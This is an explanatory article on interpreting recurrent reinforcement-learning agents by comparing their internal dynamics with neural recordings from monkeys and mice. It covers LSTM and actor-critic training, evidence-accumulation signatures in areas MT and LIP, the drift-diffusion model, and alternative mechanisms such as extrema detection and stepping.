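# Interpreting recurrent reinforcement-learning agents by comparing their internal dynamics with neural recordings

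## How the comparison works and what it can claim

Training can produce an artificial neural network that solves a task without anyone knowing how. Engineers can read every connection weight, but a list of a hundred thousand weights doesn't explain the solution. In one approach from neuroscience, researchers train a network on a task that laboratory animals have performed, record its internal activity as they would a brain's, and compare it with recordings from the animals. If the two look alike, they often conclude that the network and the brain solve the task by a similar mechanism.

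The networks are agents that receive observations and choose actions, and their weights come from training that rewarded good choices. Their elements are called units to distinguish them from neurons, the cells of a brain. For example, a toy agent might have to judge whether a noisy pattern is moving left or right. At each time step it receives one number, $x_t$, which is positive on average when the motion is rightward and negative on average when it is leftward. This number is the momentary evidence, and the running sum of these numbers is the accumulated evidence. The agent can answer "left", answer "right", or wait for another number. Monkeys do a harder version in the random-dot task, where they watch a cloud of dots, only some of which move in the same direction.

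### A network with a memory

Each unit in a network sends out a single number, which Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, liken to the spike rate of a neuron. To get it, the unit weights the activities of the units that feed it, adds them up and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. When connections run only forwards, the output depends on the present input alone, and a toy agent built that way knows $x_t$ and nothing about $x_{t-1}$. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back, so that activity at one step is part of the input at the next:

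$$h_t = \phi(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, the list of all unit activities at time $t$. The matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ hold the connection weights, $b$ is a constant offset for each unit, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The network's dynamics are the rule that leads from one hidden state to the next. Training changes this rule, but it stays fixed during a trial while the hidden state changes.

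Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, and many agents use long short-term memory (LSTM) instead, a recurrent layer with gates that control what it stores, keeps and reads out. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained agents with 128 LSTM units on the random-dot task. The standard equations are:

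$$f_t = \sigma(b_f + U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(b_i + U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(b_o + U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(b_g + U_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Each $W$ holds weights for the input, each $U$ holds weights for the previous hidden state, each $b$ is an offset, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ can control how much passes through. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new content, with values between −1 and 1. The cell state $c_t$ keeps a fraction $f_t$ of its old content and adds a fraction $i_t$ of the new. The output gate controls how much of the cell state appears in $h_t$.

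If a unit's forget and input gates are both 1, its cell state is a running sum of $g$, which a toy agent needs to accumulate evidence. With a forget gate of 0.9, each contribution shrinks to about a third after ten steps, and with a forget gate of 0, the cell state keeps nothing from earlier steps. The equations permit accumulation, among many other behaviors, but don't require it. In the last equation, cell states of 1, 2 and 3 give $\tanh$ values of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, so a cell state that rises linearly can appear in $h_t$ as a curve that flattens early. Researchers may therefore reach different conclusions about the shape of the same ramp depending on whether they record $h_t$ or $c_t$.

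### Training by reward

In supervised learning the network gets the correct output for every example, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets only a reward after it acts and has to learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. Laboratory animals also learn from rewards, such as drops of juice. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, add that some tasks depend on the animal's own confidence, for which an experimenter cannot specify a target output.

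Many agents have two output parts. The actor turns the hidden state into a probability for each action, say 0.2 for "left", 0.3 for "right" and 0.5 for waiting. The critic turns it into a prediction $V_t$ of the reward still to come. After each step, training compares the prediction with what happened:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The reward at this step is $r_t$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.61 of its value. If the critic predicted 0.6 just before the toy agent answered "right", and the answer earned a reward of 1 and ended the trial, then $\delta_t$ is 0.4, and training makes "right" more probable in similar hidden states. If the answer was wrong and earned no reward, $\delta_t$ is −0.6, and training makes "right" less probable in those states. Training also uses $\delta_t$ to correct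 the critic's predictions.

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. It works back through earlier time steps, so it also corrects the weights that shaped the agent's memory at the start of the trial. Wispinski and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common refinement that combines the errors of several steps and limits how much one update can change the actor's probabilities.

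The agent is trained without neural recordings, so any resemblance to them that appears afterwards is not the product of fitting. This is the main reason people find the resemblance impressive. However, the designers' choices can still influence it. Wispinski and colleagues chose their first layer partly because earlier work had shown that such layers approximate motion-sensitive neurons, and they chose LSTM units because recurrent networks had been found to approximate accumulation.

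### What an electrode yields

An electrode next to a neuron picks up spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and all look much the same. Their number and timing vary. Experimenters count the spikes in a short window and divide by its length to get a firing rate, so five spikes in 100 milliseconds is 50 spikes per second. Because the count differs each time a stimulus is presented, they present it repeatedly, line up the recordings on a shared event such as the onset of the stimulus or the animal's response, and average them. In *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, Andersen and Zipser (1988) plot the activity of neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex this way. Each point is the mean over eight repetitions, minus the activity before the stimulus.

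Data from an agent are far cleaner than neural recordings because software can record every unit's activity at every step. But that activity is a number, not a series of spikes, and the researcher has to decide what it represents. Song and colleagues treat each unit as the mean firing rate of a group of neurons, so plotting one unit beside one neuron gives only a loose comparison. Averaging over trials adds a problem for both kinds of data, because the average can have a shape that no single trial had.

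### The procedure

The study by Wispinski and colleagues follows a sequence that is typical of the field.

1. Choose a task for which recordings from animals exist, together with an account of what the neurons do. The account supplies a signature, a measurable pattern that neuroscientists take as a sign of a particular computation. In the random-dot task one signature is activity that ramps up or down before a choice.
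2. Train several agents that differ only in their random starting weights, since any one of them may have hit on an odd solution. Wispinski and colleagues trained ten of each main type.
3. Freeze the weights, so that changes in activity cannot come from further learning. The researchers also made each agent take its most probable action every time, which left the task as the only source of variation between trials.
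4. Run many trials in each condition and save the activity of the units. Here it was 500 trials for every combination of motion direction and coherence, the share of dots moving together.
5. Apply the neuroscientist's analysis. The researchers averaged the activity, aligned it to stimulus and response, regressed each unit's activity on coherence, and called a unit selective if the relation had a p-value below 0.05. By chance alone about six units in 128 would pass one such test, so the proportion of selective units carries the weight, and the existence of a few carries none.
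6. Compare the results with the published recordings, either by eye or with a similarity score.
7. Train controls: new agents that lack one ingredient, such as recurrence or noise in the stimulus. If the signature vanishes along with the ingredient, the ingredient mattered.

The comparison relies heavily on control agents. A ramp in one trained agent shows that such an agent can have a ramp, but determining whether the ramp has anything to do with memory requires comparing it with an agent that has no memory.

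### From parietal neurons to reward-trained agents

Researchers were comparing trained networks with neural recordings before recurrent reinforcement-learning agents existed. In the 1980s Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from area 7a, a part of the parietal cortex where the strength of many neurons' responses to a given spot on the retina depends on where the eyes point. David Zipser and Andersen then used supervised learning to train a three-layer network without recurrence to convert retinal position and eye position into a location relative to the head. The units of its middle layer came to respond much as the neurons did. Zipser and Andersen took this similarity to suggest that the brain makes the conversion with the same algorithm that the network had learned. Zipser later said that the units matched about half the neurons in the area. The network never produced the peaked dependence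 on eye position seen in 22% of the recorded cells, and Zipser and Andersen suggested that those cells might do some other job. That may be right, but excluding cells that contradict a model makes the model easier to confirm. They also noticed that the monkeys' most complicated receptive fields (the regions of the visual field that drive a neuron) looked like those of the network before training. Random weights can therefore produce a resemblance too, which is a good reason to include an untrained network among the controls.

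*A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks* (Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, 1991) replaced backpropagation with a reinforcement rule on the same problem and again produced a network that behaved like area 7a neurons. Their paper *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a* identifies the rule as a variant of associative reward-penalty. Song and colleagues later used reward to train recurrent networks on a whole set of laboratory tasks. In a 2020 review, Botvinick and colleagues still found few studies that had applied deep reinforcement learning directly to neural data. They warned that most deep reinforcement learning research pursues engineering goals and that many of its techniques have no plausible counterpart in a brain.

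That warning has become a standard objection, and Duarte, Al-Hejji and colleagues (2026) wrote *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* to answer it. Reviewers had told them that backpropagation is biologically implausible, that the offsets in the equations match nothing obvious in neurons, and that genetics and specific brain structures are missing. They grant these points but reply that every model omits something, and that deep reinforcement learning is useful because it shows core features of learning without the details of neural implementation. As evidence, they cite navigation agents without sight that developed map-like activity once they had recurrent connections. They also cite a case where AI research led to a discovery about the brain. Engineers had found it useful to predict a range of possible rewards instead of one expected value, and Dabney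 and colleagues then looked for such a code in mice and found it.

This is a convincing defence of abstract models as a source of hypotheses, but it gives no reason to think that a particular agent works like the brain area it resembles. The examples are also all successes, so they cannot show how often a resemblance is misleading.

### Two directions of inference

The same match can serve two arguments, which run in opposite directions.

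Neuroscientists start from a mechanism they believe the brain has and ask why it is there. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, describe a strategy of optimising a network for a task and seeing when its properties come to mirror those of people doing the same task. Wispinski and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that noise and recurrence were pressures behind the way primates decide. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, similarly proposes using networks to test whether a given neural change could cause a given change in behaviour.

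Interpretability researchers want to explain the network, and they use findings about the brain as hypotheses. For example, decades of work on monkeys suggest that a left-or-right decision may rest on accumulated evidence, so researchers look for accumulated evidence in the agent. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues in general for borrowing both concepts and methods from neuroscience, and points out that a worm's complete wiring diagram was not enough to explain its behaviour. Engineers with full access to an agent's weights are in much the same position. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that current criticisms of AI interpretability resemble ones that cognitive neuroscience has already had to deal with.

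Biological realism matters less when researchers use neural recordings to interpret an agent than when they use an agent to explain the brain. An agent trained by backpropagation is a poor model of a brain, but here the agent itself is being studied, and a hypothesis about it can be true wherever the hypothesis came from. However, if a researcher infers that an agent accumulates evidence from its units' resemblance to parietal neurons, and then cites the agent to explain why parietal neurons accumulate evidence, the argument is circular. Someone first has to establish the agent's mechanism without relying on that resemblance.

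How far a signature helps with that depends on the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the odds of mechanism $A$ over mechanism $B$, after one has seen signature $S$, are

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If ramps appeared in 90% of agents that accumulate evidence and in 60% of agents that do something else, finding a ramp would multiply the odds that an agent accumulates evidence by only 1.5, however closely the ramp resembled the monkey's.

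### A ladder of claims

"The agent works like the brain" can mean several things. He and colleagues recommend that each study state its level of analysis, using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels. For a cash register, the computational level is that it computes sums, the algorithmic level is that it adds digits and carries, and the implementation level is the gears or silicon it runs on. Wispinski and colleagues make their claim at the algorithmic level and leave out finer properties of neurons, such as the variance of spike counts. It helps to distinguish five claims at or near that level, ordered from weakest to strongest.

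The weakest is **same behaviour**. The toy agent, like a monkey, answers faster and more accurately when the motion is strong. Accumulation would explain this, but so would extrema detection, in which the agent waits until a single $x_t$ is large enough, without adding samples up. Strong motion produces large samples sooner, and they more often have the correct sign. When Wispinski and colleagues removed recurrence from their agents, the patterns of choice and response time remained similar, although the agents' internal activity suggested extrema detection.

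**Same signature** means that some recorded quantity inside the agent follows a pattern known from the brain. In the toy agent, the activity of one unit climbs before the agent answers "right", and climbs more steeply when the evidence is stronger. This counts against the pure extrema detector, whose activity should jump only at the decisive sample. But the finding covers only the units that someone picked out, and the rest of the network may be doing something different.

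**Same population geometry** concerns all the units together. The hidden state at each moment can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the test is whether the points for different conditions have the same arrangement as they do for a population of neurons. If the monkey's points fell along a single line from strong evidence for left to strong evidence for right, a toy agent that keeps one running sum would reproduce that line. An agent that kept separate tallies of leftward and rightward samples would also have ramping units, but its points would spread over a plane. Wispinski and colleagues require four properties of a "primate-like" agent. Two concern behaviour, and one concerns signatures in single units. The fourth is a change of mind that a decoder reads from the whole recurrent layer. The decoder uses the population's activity but doesn't compare its geometry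 with that of neurons.

**Same dynamics** means the same rule of movement as well as the same arrangement of points. Let the toy agent's hidden state be a single number that follows

$$s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + x_t$$

With $a = 1$, the agent adds up the evidence perfectly. With $a = 0.9$, it leaks some of the accumulated evidence at each step, and with $a = 1.1$, it amplifies it. In all three cases the states lie on one line, ordered by evidence. If the stimulus stops when $s = 2$, then five steps later the state is still 2 with $a = 1$, but has fallen to 1.18 with $a = 0.9$ and risen to 3.22 with $a = 1.1$.

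Recurrent networks trained by reward can develop different dynamics from those trained by supervision on the same task. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of both kinds to judge one of two noisy streams of evidence, with a cue indicating which one. Both kinds could reach high accuracy. When the researchers held the stimulus on for a long time, activity in the supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point, while activity in the reward-trained networks often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak. A trial may end before activity has settled, so the oscillation could matter less to the choice than this contrast suggests. Still, finding a brain-like mechanism in a supervised network does not establish that an agent that learned the same task by reward uses it too.

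The strict version of this claim is topological conjugacy, which holds when two systems follow the same rule once their states are continuously relabelled one to one. The relabelling can stretch distances, so two systems can have the same dynamics but different geometry. The ladder ranks claims by how much information they give about mechanism, but a higher claim does not necessarily imply every lower one.

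The strongest claim is **same causal role**, meaning that the matching activity also drives the choice in the same way in the agent and the brain. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) separates correlational from causal methods of comparing networks because activity can be present without affecting what the network does. This can happen in reward-trained agents, where the actor and critic often share one recurrent layer. A group of units in the toy agent might accumulate evidence perfectly while only the critic uses them, to predict how likely a reward is. Once the weights are frozen, the critic's prediction no longer affects the agent's choices, so a researcher could silence those units and the agent would still choose left and right as before. To claim the same causal role, researchers have to shift the accumulated evidence towards "right" in both the agent and the brain, and find that both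 then answer "right" sooner and more often.

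## Signatures of sensory encoding and evidence accumulation in the brain

Researchers who look for evidence accumulation in an agent mostly use signatures found in monkeys that judged moving dots. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion on the screen, while neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) change their firing gradually as the monkey decides. The two kinds of activity can look the same at a single moment, so it matters what researchers measure and when.

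### The random-dot task

A monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a computer plots short-lived dots in a circular window. In *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992), a set percentage of the dots, called the coherence, reappears 45 milliseconds later with a fixed shift in one direction, and the rest reappear at random places. At 100% coherence all the dots move one way, and at 0% there is only flicker. The computer picks the shifted dots afresh each time, so at 10% coherence a given dot has a 1% chance of being shifted twice in a row. The monkey therefore gains little by following one dot and has to combine brief motion signals across the window and over time. It reports the direction with a saccade, a quick eye movement, to one of two targets and gets a drop of liquid if it is right.

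In the fixed-duration version, the experimenter decides how long the monkey watches, while in the reaction-time version the monkey answers as soon as it is ready. Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen ran both in 2002, and *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reprints their measurements. Correct choices of one of the targets took 409 milliseconds on average at 51.2% coherence and 795 milliseconds at 3.2%. The two monkeys reached 82% correct at coherences of about 7% and 8% when they could answer at any time, and at about 9% and 11% when they had to watch for a full second, so being able to answer early did not reduce their accuracy.

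### Firing in MT

Britten and colleagues recorded 216 direction-selective MT neurons in three monkeys, matching the size, speed and axis of the dot pattern to each neuron. They then calculated how well a hypothetical observer could do the task using that neuron's spikes alone. The observer compares one spike count from the neuron with one from an otherwise identical neuron that has the opposite preferred direction, and picks the preferred direction of whichever fired more. For one example neuron, this rule was right 99% of the time at 12.8% coherence and 51% of the time at 0.8%. On average, the coherence at which the rule reached 82% correct was only 1.19 times the coherence at which the monkey did.

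Single MT neurons are thus nearly as sensitive to motion as the whole animal. However, the experimenters counted spikes over the full two seconds of viewing, which is itself a form of accumulation. When they counted over shorter periods, the neurons' thresholds rose.

According to Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003), in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*, an MT neuron fires a burst when the dots appear and then settles at a sustained level that depends on the direction and strength (coherence) of the motion. Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, describe the relation between this level and coherence as linear. The level rises with coherence when the dots move in the neuron's preferred direction, and falls more gently with coherence when they move the opposite way.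 On average the firing stays flat during viewing, although it fluctuates with the passing dots.

### Firing in LIP

An LIP neuron fires when a target appears in its response field, a certain part of the visual field, or when the monkey plans a saccade there. Many of these neurons keep firing after the target has gone, while the monkey waits for the cue to move. Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, put one target inside the neuron's response field, and the other target and the dots outside it. Any effect of the dots' motion on the neuron's firing therefore had to come from elsewhere in the brain.

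The experiment used the fixed-duration version of the task, with up to two seconds of viewing and then a delay. During viewing, firing went up if the monkey was going to choose the target in the neuron's response field, and tended to go down if it was going to choose the other target. This held even on error trials, where the firing of a purely sensory neuron would have followed the motion of the dots rather than the choice. Stronger motion towards the response field produced larger and earlier responses. But a monkey with two seconds to watch may decide after half a second, and the later activity could then reflect a finished plan to move its eyes.

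The reaction-time version largely removes this problem, since the monkey responds soon after it decides. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* (Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen, 2014) describes how firing changes in these trials. For the first 200 milliseconds, firing dips and recovers, whatever the coherence. It then ramps, more steeply when the dots move more strongly towards the target in the response field. About 75 milliseconds before a saccade to that target, firing reaches the same level regardless of motion strength or reaction time.

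Hanks and colleagues kept only neurons that showed selective, persistent activity in simpler eye-movement tasks. Researchers record every unit in an agent, so the share of units that ramp has no direct counterpart in these data. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* (Zhang, Yin and Yang, 2022) also lists the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus as places outside LIP where researchers have found ramping. A ramping unit is therefore weak grounds for calling an agent's layer "LIP-like" in particular.

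### Telling a level from a slope

The activity level of an encoding unit tracks the momentary evidence. In an accumulating unit, the rate of change tracks it. Suppose that $C$ is the coherence, counted as positive for one direction and negative for the other, and that two idealised units start from 20 spikes per second:

$$r_{\text{enc}}(t) = 20 + 40\,C \qquad\qquad r_{\text{acc}}(t) = 20 + 100\,C\,t$$

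At 50% coherence the encoding unit fires at 40 spikes per second for as long as the dots move. The accumulating unit fires at 30 after 0.2 seconds, at 40 after 0.4 seconds and at 50 after 0.6 seconds. Hanks and colleagues fit the same kind of line to two different measurements:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C$$

If $y$ is the firing rate in a short window, $\beta_1$ shows whether the level of firing depends on coherence. If $y$ is the buildup rate, the slope of firing over time, $\beta_1$ shows whether the ramp depends on coherence. In the example, regressing the level at 0.4 seconds on coherence gives a $\beta_1$ of 40 for both units, so this regression alone can't distinguish them. Regressing the buildup rate on coherence does, giving 0 for the encoding unit and 100 for the accumulating unit. Repeating the level regression in later windows also works, because $\beta_1$ stays at 40 for the encoding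 unit and keeps growing for the accumulating unit.

The window for measuring the slope has to start early because a leaky accumulator levels off. One that keeps 90% of its content at each step approaches a ceiling of ten times the average input and covers 88% of the distance in twenty steps. After that, its activity looks much like an encoding unit's. Hanks and colleagues began their window 200 milliseconds after motion onset, when coherence first affects LIP firing. They found that the buildup rate depended on coherence in both monkeys.

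When evidence arrives in separate pieces, researchers can instead trace how long each piece affects neural activity. Zhang and colleagues showed two monkeys six coloured shapes in a row, each with a weight that changed the odds of a large reward. In most of the 207 LIP neurons they recorded, a shape's weight had an early effect that faded within about a second, as expected of sensory encoding. The evidence for one target or the other had a later, lasting effect, as expected of a running sum. Neurons that carried one signal strongly tended to carry the other strongly too. A single neuron's activity can thus have both an encoding and an accumulating component, which researchers may miss if they sort an agent's units into one class or the other.

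### Why researchers align the activity twice

Response times vary, so researchers need one average of firing rates aligned to the start of the motion and another aligned to the saccade. Suppose firing climbs steadily from 20 to 60 spikes per second, over 400 milliseconds in one trial and 800 in another. Aligning the trials to motion onset shows the difference in slope, because at 400 milliseconds the rates are 60 and 40 spikes per second. Aligning them to the saccade shows that firing ends at the same level, 60 spikes per second, in both trials.

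Either average can also mislead if it includes every spike. Trials with the steepest ramps end soonest, so the average aligned to motion onset becomes too shallow as they drop out. Hanks and colleagues therefore stopped measuring the slope once half the trials had ended. They also excluded the last 100 milliseconds before the saccade from averages aligned to motion onset, to keep out activity tied to the eye movement, and the first 200 milliseconds of motion from averages aligned to the saccade, to keep out the initial dip. An agent's units can show the same artefacts if its response times vary, so a fair comparison needs the same exclusions.

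### The drift-diffusion model

Adding samples up improves accuracy because the signal grows faster than the noise. Suppose that each sample $x_t$ has a mean of 0.5 in favour of the correct answer and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of $n$ independent samples has a mean of $0.5n$ but a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{n}$. If the samples follow a normal distribution, the sum has the correct sign with probability

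$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(0.5\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 69% after one sample, 84% after four and 93% after nine.

The drift-diffusion model adds a rule for when to stop. In continuous time, the decision variable $v$ starts at 0 and follows

$$dv = kC\,dt + dW$$

Here $kC$ is the drift, the average evidence per unit of time, and $k$ sets how sensitive the observer is to coherence. The term $dW$ is random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The observer chooses one direction when $v$ reaches $+B$ and the other when it reaches $-B$. The response time is the time to reach the bound plus a non-decision time for seeing the stimulus and moving the eyes. For a fixed bound, accuracy and mean decision time are

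$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2kCB}} \qquad\qquad \bar{T} = \frac{B}{kC}\tanh(kCB)$$

With a drift of 0.5 and a bound of 3, the observer decides after 5.4 time units on average and is right 95% of the time. An observer who watched for a fixed time on every trial would need about 11 units to be as accurate. The bound saves time by ending a trial early when the evidence happens to be clear.

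People connected this model with LIP because its drift depends on coherence, as the slope of the LIP ramp does, and its bound resembles the common level before the saccade. The match is closer in an equivalent version with two accumulators, one for each target, that race to a bound while evidence for one counts against the other. Only the winning accumulator has to reach the bound, which is why the common level is specific to choices of the target in the response field.

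Mazurek and colleagues modelled evidence accumulation with simulated neurons. Two pools of MT neurons preferred opposite directions of motion, and two LIP pools added up the difference between them over time. The model chose a direction when one LIP pool reached 55 spikes per second, 15 above its baseline. The researchers fitted only this threshold to behaviour, using the monkeys' overall accuracy, and the model's curve of accuracy against motion coherence then had a similar shape to the monkeys'. This makes it plausible that LIP neurons sum the output of MT. But Huk and Meister warn that a neural correlate of a process does not necessarily reveal the computation behind it. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) also discuss an analysis in which LIP firing jumps in a single step on each trial and ramps only when averaged across trials.

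A fixed bound also predicts that, at a given coherence, quick and slow decisions are equally accurate, so errors should take as long as correct choices. In Roitman and Shadlen's data, errors were slower. At 12.8% coherence, choices of the target in the response field took 777 milliseconds when wrong and 672 when right. A collapsing bound, $B(t)$, which falls over time, can explain this. As it falls, the observer needs less evidence to decide, so late decisions are less accurate. Drift that varies from trial to trial would also produce slow errors, so response times alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

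### Speed, accuracy and the starting level

Hanks and colleagues tested whether two monkeys lowered their bound when they were in more of a hurry. In the speed regime, the monkeys got their reward immediately after a correct answer. In the accuracy regime, the reward came no earlier than 600–800 milliseconds after the motion began, so answering very fast didn't bring it sooner. Each regime lasted many days. The monkeys took about 160–175 milliseconds longer to answer in the accuracy regime and were right more often.

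In the model, the difference came mostly from the excursion, the distance from the start of accumulation to the bound, which was 43% shorter in the speed regime. In the example above, shortening the bound of 3 by 43% would cut accuracy from 95% to 85% and the decision time from 5.4 to 2.4 units. The brain could shorten the excursion either by lowering the firing rate that ends the decision or by adding an equal amount of activity to both accumulators, so that they start closer to that rate. Both produce exactly the same choices and response times, so only neural recordings can distinguish them.

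The researchers recorded 70 LIP neurons, 35 in each regime. Firing rates just before the saccade did not differ significantly between regimes in either monkey. To test whether the starting point had moved, they averaged firing over all coherences and both directions, so the evidence cancelled out. This average was higher in the speed regime, from before motion onset in one monkey and from 100 milliseconds after it in the other. It also grew during the trial, and researchers call this growth urgency. Steady growth in both accumulators has the same effect as a collapsing bound.

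Hanks and colleagues then checked whether the extra activity was large enough to explain the behaviour. They measured the remaining excursion at each moment as

$$E(t) = r_b - r_0 - r_\infty \frac{t}{t + t_{1/2}}$$

where $r_b$ is the firing rate just before the saccade, $r_0$ the evidence-independent rate when accumulation begins, and $r_\infty$ the most that urgency can add. The constant $t_{1/2}$ is the time by which half of that has arrived. They set the model's bound to $\alpha E(t)$, with the same scale factor $\alpha$, sensitivity and non-decision time in both regimes. Only the neural measurements could make the regimes differ, and the model still accounted for 97% and 99% of the variance in the two monkeys' behaviour. In a model comparison, the growing part of the signal explained the change better than the starting level did.

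This is unusually strong support for the accumulation account, because a quantity measured in neurons predicted the size of a change in behaviour. The evidence for an unchanged bound is weaker. It rests on a difference that was not statistically significant, and the two regimes involved different neurons, whose rates the researchers had to normalise before comparing them. In another task, though, Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen (2008) gave monkeys either two or four possible directions and found that LIP firing started lower with four but reached a common level by the end, which also suggests an unchanged bound.

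Researchers can look for the same pattern in agents. If training penalised delay more heavily for one agent than for another, researchers can use the agents' hidden states, but not their response times, to tell whether the faster agent starts from a higher baseline or stops at a lower threshold.

### Sequences in the hippocampus and rising activity before leaving a patch

Accumulated evidence can appear as a sequence of active cells instead of a ramp. Edward Nieh and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in the hippocampus*, trained mice to run down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and turn towards the side that had more. They recorded hippocampal cells with a fluorescent indicator of activity. Individual cells were active at particular combinations of position and accumulated evidence, measured as the difference between the tower counts. As the mouse ran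 and the evidence grew, activity passed from one cell to the next, in an order that depended on which side had shown more towers.

The regressions used for LIP can miss such cells completely. If a cell fires most when the right side leads by three towers, and equally little at zero and at six, a straight line fitted over that range has a slope of zero. Researchers instead measure activity for each combination of position and evidence, and order the cells by where their activity peaks. They have to find the order on one half of the trials and plot the other half, because sorting random activity by its peaks also produces a diagonal. They also have to include position in the analysis, because the lead tends to grow as the mouse moves, so a cell that tracks only position could appear to track evidence.

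Benjamin Hayden, John Pearson and Michael Platt studied a slower decision in *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment* (2011). A monkey could keep choosing a "patch" that gave less juice each time, or leave and wait out a "travel time" before a fresh supply. The longer the travel time, the later it is best to leave. If a patch yields 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 drops at one reward per second, the best time to leave is after the third reward when travel takes two seconds, and after the fourth when it takes six.

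Neurons in the monkeys' dorsal anterior cingulate cortex responded around each choice. The response grew over successive decisions to stay, and the monkey left when it reached a certain level. When travel times were longer, the response grew more slowly and the monkey left at a higher level. In LIP, by contrast, the final level stayed about the same when monkeys hurried. The cingulate signal resembles accumulation to a bound, but the monkey had little noisy evidence to average because the juice shrank in a largely predictable way. Hayden and colleagues interpret the signal as the relative value of leaving. Activity that rises to a threshold can therefore mark an approaching decision without being a sum of sensory evidence.

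## Other mechanisms that produce the same signatures

An agent that never adds up evidence can still answer faster and more accurately when the evidence is stronger, and can still have units whose average activity ramps before it answers. In extrema detection, the agent waits for a single sample large enough to settle the choice. In the snapshot strategy, it uses only one sample, taken at a random moment. Under the stepping hypothesis, which concerns activity rather than strategy, a neuron or unit jumps from one level to another at a time that varies between trials, so the ramp appears only in the average over trials.

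### High accuracy without adding up

Suppose again that each sample has a mean of 0.5 in favour of the correct answer and a standard deviation of 1. An observer who goes by the sign of the first sample is right 69% of the time. Another observer ignores every sample between −2 and +2 and answers as soon as one falls outside that range. A given sample exceeds +2 with probability $p_+ = 0.0668$ and falls below −2 with probability $p_- = 0.0062$. The samples in between have no effect, so

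$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-} \approx 0.91 \qquad\qquad \bar{n} = \frac{1}{p_+ + p_-} \approx 13.7$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of samples until the answer. Accuracy has gone from 69% to 91% although the observer remembers nothing, because an extreme sample is more likely than an ordinary one to have the correct sign. The cost is time. Someone who adds up samples is 92% accurate after eight.

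The extrema detector also reproduces the usual effects of difficulty. If the mean rises to 1, it answers after 6.2 samples on average and is right 99% of the time, whereas with a mean of 0 it takes 22 samples and performs at chance. It also shows a speed-accuracy tradeoff, since raising the threshold from 2 to 3 increases accuracy to 96% but lengthens the wait to 155 samples. Errors take as long as correct choices, as in a drift-diffusion model with a fixed bound.

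### Steps that average to a ramp

A neuron's firing rate might step from 10 to 40 spikes per second at 200 milliseconds on one trial, and at 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds on three others. The rate is never between 10 and 40 on any trial, but the average across trials rises from 10 to 40 in four steps of 7.5. With a hundred trials and scattered step times, the average would look like a smooth ramp. If stronger motion moves the four steps to 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds, the average climbs twice as steeply to the same final level.

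An extrema detector could produce such steps. For example, a unit's activity might jump from 10 to 40 when the decisive sample arrives and stay there until the end of a fixed-duration trial. After five samples, the unit has jumped in 32% of trials if the samples have a mean of 0.5, and in 58% if they have a mean of 1. Its activity at that point, averaged over correct trials, is about 19.5 with the weaker evidence and 27.5 with the stronger. Measuring how the slope depends on coherence therefore can't distinguish accumulation from stepping.

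### What behaviour can rule out

In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated observers that integrate (accumulate) evidence, observers that detect extrema and observers that take snapshots. They applied the usual tests for integration to all three, and most of the tests could not distinguish between the strategies.

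In a fixed-duration task, one test adds a brief pulse of motion at a random time and measures how much it affects the choice. An observer who adds up all the evidence gives every moment the same weight, but a snapshot observer can produce the same flat profile because its one sample is as likely to fall late as early. The extrema detector's profile should decline, since a late sample counts only if no earlier one was extreme. When extreme samples are rare, the decline is so slight that it was hard to detect even with tens of thousands of trials.

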